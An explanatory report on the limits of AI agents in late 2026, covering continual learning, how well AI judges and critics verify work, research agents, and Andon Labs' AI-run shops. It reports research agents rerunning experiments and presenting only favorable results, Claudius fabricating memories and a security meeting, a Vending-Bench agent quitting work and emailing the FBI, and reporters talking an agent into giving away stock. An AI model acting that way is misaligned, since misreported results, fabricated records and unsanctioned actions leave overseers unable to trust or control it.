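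The weights can also change after release. Low-rank adaptation, a method that takes few computing resources, adds a small set of new weights without changing the original ones. This protects old knowledge but works only for modest changes. In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could in principle resemble the way people learn at work, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own results and need many more examples, but Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought that simple fine-tuning, or additional training on examples, would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't built it into a convenient product.

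Greenblatt also objected that agents fail at most useful tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025, agents could not match a human programmer given three hours. He thought this was because they were poor at working as agents or got confused, not because they lacked knowledge they would have gained with more time. Much of the evidence from the freelance projects supports him. Some agents delivered empty files, for example, and six months with the client would not have fixed that. Learning on the job probably becomes the bottleneck once an agent can do a competent first day's work, and by autumn 2026 some agents were getting close to that in some jobs.

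### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge. Transformer quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected companies to release something under that name that year, but thought human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years.

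The most discussed new methods came from Google. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning divides a network into parts that change quickly and parts that change slowly, so that learning new information doesn't have to erase the old. A model built this way, called HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google had not tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in real work.

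*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, measures how well leading agents learn from experience at work, whatever the method. It contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, written with the help of more than 50 experts. Each task has five levels that an agent must pass in order, and the later levels build on experience from the earlier ones. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and scaffold. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

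The gain of 5.3 points is small, and it is the most direct evidence about learning of the three figures. The other two are harder to interpret. An agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reaches would complete all five in 0.75^5, or 24%, of the tasks and pass about 46% of all levels, close to the best system's scores. Those scores are therefore consistent with no learning, but equally with some learning if the later levels are harder and experience made up for the difference.

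*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) is designed to avoid this ambiguity. Its six sets of tasks, which include database queries and demand forecasts, are built around hidden patterns that a model could not have seen in training. An agent can improve only by working out these patterns from earlier tasks and using them in later ones, much as a new employee learns when the warehouse sends its invoices.

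## Checking one's own work

Workers decide whether their work is good enough before they hand it in. A bookkeeper, for example, compares the accounts with the bank statement and rechecks the entries if the two disagree. The AI agents given freelance work in 2025 mostly did not check their work this way, and many handed in work with obvious faults.

An agent can easily produce ten drawings and hand in one, but the quality of the one it hands in depends heavily on how well the verifier can pick out the best.

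### How much a verifier can guarantee

Suppose a share p of an agent's attempts is correct. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Of all attempts, a share pt is then both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted anyway. The chance that accepted work is correct is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

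Suppose an agent gets 30% of its attempts right, and its verifier accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier would accept on average 27 correct ones and 21 wrong ones, so only 56% of the accepted work would be correct. More attempts make the agent more likely to have something to hand in, but each accepted attempt still has the same 56% chance of being correct. If the verifier accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, it would let through 3.5 of them on average, and 89% of the accepted work would be correct.

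The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that accepted work is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The verifier's effect depends only on the ratio t/f. A strict verifier that rejects half of the good work can still be excellent if it passes almost no bad work, though the agent will need more attempts. The formula also shows that an agent that rarely succeeds needs a much better verifier. The table keeps t at 0.9 and compares an agent that succeeds 30% of the time with one that succeeds 2.5% of the time, which was the best automation rate of 2025.

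| Wrong work accepted (f) | Accepted work correct, p = 30% | Accepted work correct, p = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 7% |
| 5% | 89% | 32% |
| 1% | 97% | 70% |
| 0.1% | more than 99% | 96% |

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. On a mix of easy and hard tasks, retrying can make the delivered work worse. The agent finishes the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later acceptances come increasingly from tasks it cannot do, where every acceptance is a mistake.

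### The automated judge for freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it tried to replace the people who score the Remote Labor Index. It built a judge from a leading AI agent, which opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. To calibrate the judge, the Center took four older systems whose work people had already rated. It adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about as many projects as the people had, 3.3% of the total. Then it applied the judge to two newer models:

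| System | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These figures set limits on f, the judge's rate of false acceptance. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects. Even if that included every good project, the rest were bad, so the judge accepted at least 12% of the bad ones. For Opus 4.8 the minimum is 11%. For the older systems, f cannot have been much above 3%, since the judge accepted only about 3% of all their projects. So f was roughly four or more times as high for the newer models. At most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were good enough for a client.

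The calibration could not have prevented this, because it matched only the total number of accepted projects, and a judge can accept the right number but choose the wrong ones. The judge did rank the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it remains useful for comparing models.

GPT-5.5's bathroom project, which paired an attractive generated picture with a misshapen 3D model, shows how an AI judge goes wrong. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, turn the model around and compare its shape with the picture. Operating professional software is among the tasks today's agents do worst, so an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the AI workers it grades. This probably also explains why the errors appeared with the newer models. An empty file is easy to spot, but better models produce work that looks finished, and its faults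 take more skill to find.

Other developers have had similar trouble. The Center cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, whose automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

### A critic that did help

In the same round of tests, the Center for AI Safety used a second AI checker with more success. It had noticed that worker agents were too optimistic about their own output and seldom looked at it critically, so it gave each worker an independent critic. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The worker then revised its draft, and the cycle repeated until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center reports that this improved results and let agents use a larger budget to produce better deliverables, though it gives no figure for the gain.

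A critic that misses many faults can still be useful, but a judge that misses as many is unreliable because it counts bad projects as successes. When the critic misses a fault, the draft is no worse than before, and every fault it does find gives the worker something to fix. In the formula, a good critic raises p, the share of work that is correct, while a judge can only select from work already produced.

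The critic's approval was still a poor guarantee that people would accept the work. The Center had set the budgets high enough that most projects did not exhaust them, so the critic's approval must have ended the cycle in many cases. Yet people rejected more than 84% of even the best model's projects.

### Models reviewing their own reasoning

Researchers had tried to get models to correct themselves well before agents could open a 3D file. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple procedure in which a model answers a question, is told to review its answer and report any problems, and then answers again using that review. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

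| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Self-review lowered all of these scores. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the true answer to stop the model as soon as it was right. The last column reproduces that setup, in which a model can never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test under those conditions.

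A little algebra shows how hard the unguided task is. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, b the chance that a review spoils a correct answer, and c the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The review helps only if

(1 − a) × c > a × b

GPT-4's initial accuracy on GSM8K was 0.955, so for review to raise its score, it would have had to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. Careless review is therefore riskier for a model that is already more accurate. GPT-3.5 faced a lower threshold but still spoiled more answers on GSM8K than it repaired. Huang and colleagues conclude that models of the time could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

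Huang and colleagues also found two less obvious reasons for self-correction's good reputation. In one earlier study, the instructions for the review contained requirements that the original question had left out. When Huang's team added those requirements to the question, the first answers scored 81.8% and the review lowered the score to 75.1%. In another study, several copies of a model debated the answer. With nine responses in total, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

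Models seem to have had trouble finding mistakes rather than fixing them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reported that models could correct an error once someone told them where it was.

### What has changed since 2023

Reasoning models are different. DeepSeek's model learned to recheck its work during reinforcement learning, which rewarded it only when its final answer was correct, so a habit of changing correct answers to wrong ones would have reduced its reward. The models that Huang and colleagues tested had no such training.

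Better evidence that checking has improved comes from economics. In early 2026, a project at the University of Zurich had AI write 1,000 papers estimating the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, far too many for people to check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) cataloged the errors such papers can contain and measured what share AI checkers detect. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, found 99%. The cost of finding half of the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year.

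The 99% applies to cases with a single error of a kind in the catalog. Detection gets worse when a paper has several errors, as bad papers usually do. The checkers' stated confidence is also too unreliable to determine which papers a person can safely skip. A high detection rate keeps f low but doesn't guarantee a high t, because a checker that flagged every paper would also find every error.

This result and the failure of the freelance judge date from the same summer. The checkers probably did better because they worked from a written list of faults and because an economics paper consists of text, numbers and code, which models read well. The freelance judge had to operate design software and apply the standard of a reasonable client, which nobody has managed to write down as a list.

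### Passing tests and being fit to use

Programmers have long used tests to verify code automatically. These are small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones, but they check only what somebody thought to test. METR (2025) measured the effect of this limitation in August 2025 with 18 real tasks from two of the open-source projects in its first developer trial. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the developers' tests.

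The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none could be merged into a project's main code without further work, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation, three had problems with formatting, and one had a fault in its main function.

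Submissions judged "not ready to merge" varied widely in how much work they still needed, however. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task takes a developer. An assistant that does two thirds of the work is useful if someone is available to finish it. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules than most software needs. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who may have judged differently from the people in charge of the projects.

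METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) removed the last of these doubts. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), nearly all of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

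That last figure shows that human verifiers are noisy too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem, some because they broke other code, and many because they worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared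 when it looked only at models that had been the best when they were released.

METR does not think the gap reflects a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually get feedback and revise their work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study's exact figures are out of date, but the two standards still differ.

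Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI notes that this may happen because developers often write a test to confirm one particular fix. Such rejections lower t in the formula. METR looked for them in its sample and found one among 27 issues.

### Research results that look better than they are

An AI system that does research has to judge its own work when nobody has written tests for it. In a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The papers fell short partly because the agents misjudged how good a paper must be to deserve publication. The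 agents also handled dead ends badly and drifted from their instructions.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that shows more directly how agents treat their own results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After a correction for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and it seems to have copied that part from older work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

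Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and reported the favorable ones. Even if a method changes nothing, the best of ten runs will score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Both agents also described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective.

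Repeating the runs was worse than failing to notice a fault, as GPT-6 Astra did when it mistook its own token limit for a finding. The logs show that both models recognized that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the explanation, a person had to check every result, which takes up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

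Newer models probably knew of the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without mentioning where the idea came from, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method, which was known to work, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent in this position has to decide whether the idea is bad or its own version has a bug.

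The problem has also appeared outside that one laboratory's test. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported in December 2026 on an assessment of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. Only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the scientists' criteria. The assessment also showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript, since a polished paper can hide a bad experiment much as GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom hid a bad 3D model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise found that an automated reviewer could not be trusted by itself, and that reviews that included the underlying files uncovered more kinds of failure.

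### Judging ideas before the work begins

A researcher also has to choose which idea to pursue before there are any results to inspect. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, call this judgment a fundamental bottleneck for automated research, because a poor choice can waste all the time and computing spent on it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced researchers' judgments of proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose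 scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a researcher would agree with the labels for which proposal was better in 77% of these pairs.

The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Most models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions.

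The test is imprecise, though. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score five points above or below 50%, so small differences between models could be due to chance. A reader who commented on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and the model had too little to work with. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More deliberation might help a model, and more time might also change some of the human labels. The labels are also only opinions about which research is promising, and nobody has carried out the proposals to check them.

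### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics written in a formal language is at the opposite extreme. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Only a bug could make it accept an invalid proof, so f is close to zero.

When f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. Suppose only one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects the rest for minor errors in the formal language. The agent will need about 1,100 attempts on average to get a proof accepted, but that proof will be valid. If the checker also accepted 5% of wrong work, the agent would get its first acceptance after about 20 attempts, but the accepted work would have less than a 2% chance of being correct.

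A reliable final check also makes long deliberation safer. A model can follow a hundred bad ideas and lose only computing time, because none of them will pass. Reliable checks also help in training. A program that compares final answers can reward correct attempts almost without error, which is one reason progress has been so uneven. By contrast, with a verifier like the one in the first example (p = 0.3, t = 0.9, f = 0.3), 44% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

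The results fit this account. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of that test in early 2026. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% at maximum reasoning effort, although people accepted few of its freelance projects. A model does not see the answers during the test, so it benefits there mostly from its training.

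Whether other work can catch up depends partly on whether AI judges become good enough to replace exact checks. METR wrote in 2025 that if such judges can provide useful rewards for documentation and code quality, the gap between code that passes tests and code that is ready to merge is less likely to last. The economics checkers suggest that this is possible for some kinds of work, but the freelance judge shows how a checker can fail on others.

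Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Ordinary office work has similar partial checks. If a bookkeeper's totals don't match the bank statement, something is wrong. But the totals still match when an expense is in the wrong category, and the right category may depend on something the client mentioned six months ago.

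## Running a shop for months with limited memory

Since early 2025, the startup Andon Labs has tested how AI agents handle work that lasts months by having them run shops. It began with a simulated vending machine, then set up a small real shop with Anthropic, and in 2026 opened a San Francisco store with an AI manager and human staff. Ordering stock and setting prices rarely take much reasoning, but a shopkeeper has to keep making sensible decisions and remember earlier ones. The agents forgot things, but that explains only some of their failures.

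### What happens when the context window fills

A model works only from the text in its context window. For a shopkeeping agent, this includes its instructions, recent emails, the results of its tool requests and often its own deliberation. Suppose the window has room for W tokens of history, and each step adds *a* tokens of messages and results and *d* tokens of deliberation. The number of past steps the agent still has in view is then

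W / (a + d)

If the context window holds W = 30,000 tokens and each step uses a = 500, an agent that does not deliberate has its last 60 steps in context. If it also writes 1,000 tokens of deliberation at each step and the scaffold keeps them, only the last 20 steps fit. The scaffold can save space by deleting old deliberation, but the agent then loses the reasons for its decisions.

Once the window is full, the scaffold has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. A summary of a shop's first month might mention that the agent wrote a staff handbook but leave out its rule about lateness. Notes stored outside the window can preserve the rule, but the agent has to write it down, realize months later that it needs it, and find the right note. Realizing that it needs the rule is hard because the window may contain nothing to suggest that the rule exists.

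A bigger context window helps only if the model can use a long text well. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a longer history made many models less accurate, even when it contained no errors and everything they needed was still in the window. The largest models lost hardly any accuracy.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, began with a simulation called *Vending-Bench*. Each agent got $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched for products, ordered them from wholesalers by email and told a second agent, which stood in for a human helper, to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another AI model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula set each day's sales according to price, weather and day of the week.

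In most runs, the agent could read the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also keep notes in a scratchpad, a list of labeled facts and a database searchable by meaning. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task ran the machine for five hours. The score was net worth, which counts cash and unsold stock.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day window filled |
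|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
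| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The only reasoning model in the group, o3-mini, earned far less on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it was slightly more dependable, increasing its net worth in four of its five runs, compared with three for Sonnet. In its best run, Sonnet tracked average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human had not noticed.

Many failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived before they had. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon.

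In its shortest run, Sonnet mistook this error for a system failure. It also assumed that ten days without sales would bankrupt the business, when the rule was ten days in a row of being unable to pay the $2 daily fee. Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, and when it noticed that the fee was still leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. It then refused to continue, saying "the business is dead", although it still had $476.

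The worst o3-mini run also started with a misunderstood delivery. Later, the model began writing that it was moving on to the next day instead of requesting this in the required format. It did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after writing that its business had failed and doing nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then reread an email and found that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again, found the goods and made some sales.

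### Whether a full window caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. They compared the last two columns of the table across the nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. In the abstract, they suggest that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", but in the main text they claim more cautiously that growing input cannot be the only cause.

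The low correlation depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, although its window didn't fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. But this does not show that full windows cause failures either, because an agent that uses many messages per simulated day will reach every stage of the run in fewer days, including the point where its window fills.

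The timing of the failures is more informative. Trouble should start while the text is still growing if long text itself confuses a model, but after the window fills if the cause is the loss of old information. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the window filled, on average, so forgetting could be the cause. The logs give this explanation less support, because the agents usually went wrong over a delivery email only a few days old, which would normally still have been in the window.

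Self-conditioning may also be why small mistakes grew into disasters, since each alarmed email became part of the context for the next one. It might also help explain why GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory when Backlund and Petersson ran it with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history. They take this as a sign that models handle long inputs poorly, but a shorter history also removes old mistakes sooner. With five runs of a small model at each setting, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

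The agents also made poor use of their notes. GPT-4o mini did not use its memory tools noticeably more when it could see less of its history. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad and never reread them, though writing them may have helped it think. The human used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which are easy to forget and would be needed again.

### Claude's shop in the Anthropic office

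Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so, in spring 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. It also had tools for keeping notes, such as on cash flow, because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window.

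The shop lost money. Its steepest losses came after employees started a craze for tungsten cubes. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, bought a large number of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

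Its discounts look more like a memory problem. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a good point and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten the decision, or remembered it and given in when the next customer asked. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase, but it also suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

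Claudius also invented memories. On March 31, it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team, then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that had never taken place. According to these notes, someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fools' joke. Claudius then went back to work. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, but it shows that an agent's notes can preserve false information.

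### Procedures that made remembering less necessary

The shop did better in its second phase. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, reported that weeks with a loss had become rare and that Claudius had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could set itself reminders, and could always see what it had paid for each item in stock.

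According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. If the agent has to look up the cost every time, it doesn't need to remember that it lost money the last time it guessed.

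Andon Labs and Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions at about the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to better record-keeping alone. The customers had also grown tired of pushing for discounts.

A second agent, meant to impose discipline as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

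The remaining failures had little to do with forgetting. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a vending machine, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

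### Andon Market and the forgotten handbook

The San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the books, candles and games on the shelves, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It could watch the shop through security cameras and communicate by phone and email. Luna ran on Claude, but the sources disagree on which model. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the newer Opus 4.8.

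The store soon had problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Moneywise describes an interview in which Luna explained why a certain tea suited the store, although Andon Market does not sell tea. Checking the stock list would have prevented the mistake, and Luna sent a correction within minutes of the call.

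The best-documented failure of memory led to an employee's dismissal in July, which Perrigo (2026) covered for Time in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The case began with a handbook that Luna wrote six days before hiring the employee. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued.

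The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. Luna had also told staff not to worry about being late, as Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) notes in its summary of Time's report.

Eventually an Andon Labs staff member asked Luna to find and review the handbook. Luna noticed the pattern and recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that the employee had already received several warnings in person, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Andon Labs called this a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs the store's staff, reviewed the decision and carried it out.

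The handbook was still in storage, and Luna found it as soon as someone asked. It also applied the rule sensibly, since the handbook prescribed a formal warning. But it had not looked for the rule without a prompt. A reminder to check the handbook after every late arrival might have fixed this, but a larger store of notes would not have.

Forgetting does not fully explain Luna's leniency, since a manager with no handbook would probably have acted when someone was late for three quarters of their shifts. Andon Labs cofounder Lukas Petersson told reporters that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna's leniency resembles Claudius's generosity with discounts, and a longer memory would not necessarily fix either. The Star reports that when Andon Labs replayed the case with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision and weaker ones hesitated more. That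 comparison covers only the decision, and a model that decides firmly could still fail to look up the rule.

The store's finances are even weaker evidence about memory. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), another retelling of Time's report. That is almost $7,800 a month, but some of the money presumably paid for fittings and stock, and many new shops with human managers also lose money at first. Petersson thought lenient management and poor business judgment might both have contributed. By mid-August the store had still not made a profit, and the headline of a September Slashdot post described it as having no customers and losing money fast.

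### Longer runs in late 2026

By late 2026, some models had context windows of one or two million tokens, at least 33 times the history that most Vending-Bench agents had in view. Keeping a long history in context had also become cheap. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input but $0.20 per million for text that the system has already processed and stored. Rereading 100,000 tokens of history at each of 1,000 steps would cost about $20 at the lower price and $800 at the higher one.

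Tests of AI shopkeepers had also become longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, another version has several agents compete with one machine each, and others are set in a supermarket or in up to four online stores. The paper also points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some of the newer tests score separate parts of the business or trace gains and losses to particular actions. Andon Market's bank balance likewise does not separate the cost of forgotten rules from the cost of unsold books.

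Agents can now also work for much longer on suitable tasks. In its own testing, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Dividing the work this way saves memory because each subagent can use its own context window and return only a result. Andon Labs organizes its businesses similarly, with a lead agent and subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026).

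Managing a shop for several months is still very different from engineering for several days. Programmers leave much of their work in files, so an agent that returns to code finds the current version there, often with tests that fail if the agent breaks something. A shop manager's promise to a customer may exist only in an old message, and an employee's 17 late arrivals may be scattered over 23 days. The agent has to connect these facts without a failing test to show that anything is wrong.

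## Instructions that leave out what the client wants

Luna could have found the rule about lateness in a file, but clients often judge work by requirements they never write down. Someone who orders a website may assume that it will work on a phone, and will reject one that doesn't. Such an order is an underspecified task, one whose instructions leave out requirements the client will use to judge the result. Unlike much unwritten workplace knowledge, such a requirement usually fits in one sentence, and the client could supply it if asked.

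### Why test questions are complete

A benchmark is unfair if it checks for something the instructions never mentioned, because it will fail good solutions. In programming benchmarks, avoiding this problem leads to very detailed instructions. Henry Ehrenberg explains in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) that anyone who writes an automated test in advance has to know exactly which functions it will call and what they should return, so the instructions must specify both.

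Benchmark designers therefore treat a missing requirement as a defect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists underspecified problem descriptions as one of the original SWE-bench's three main faults, and the Verified version leaves those problems out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, in some cases because hidden tests enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt.

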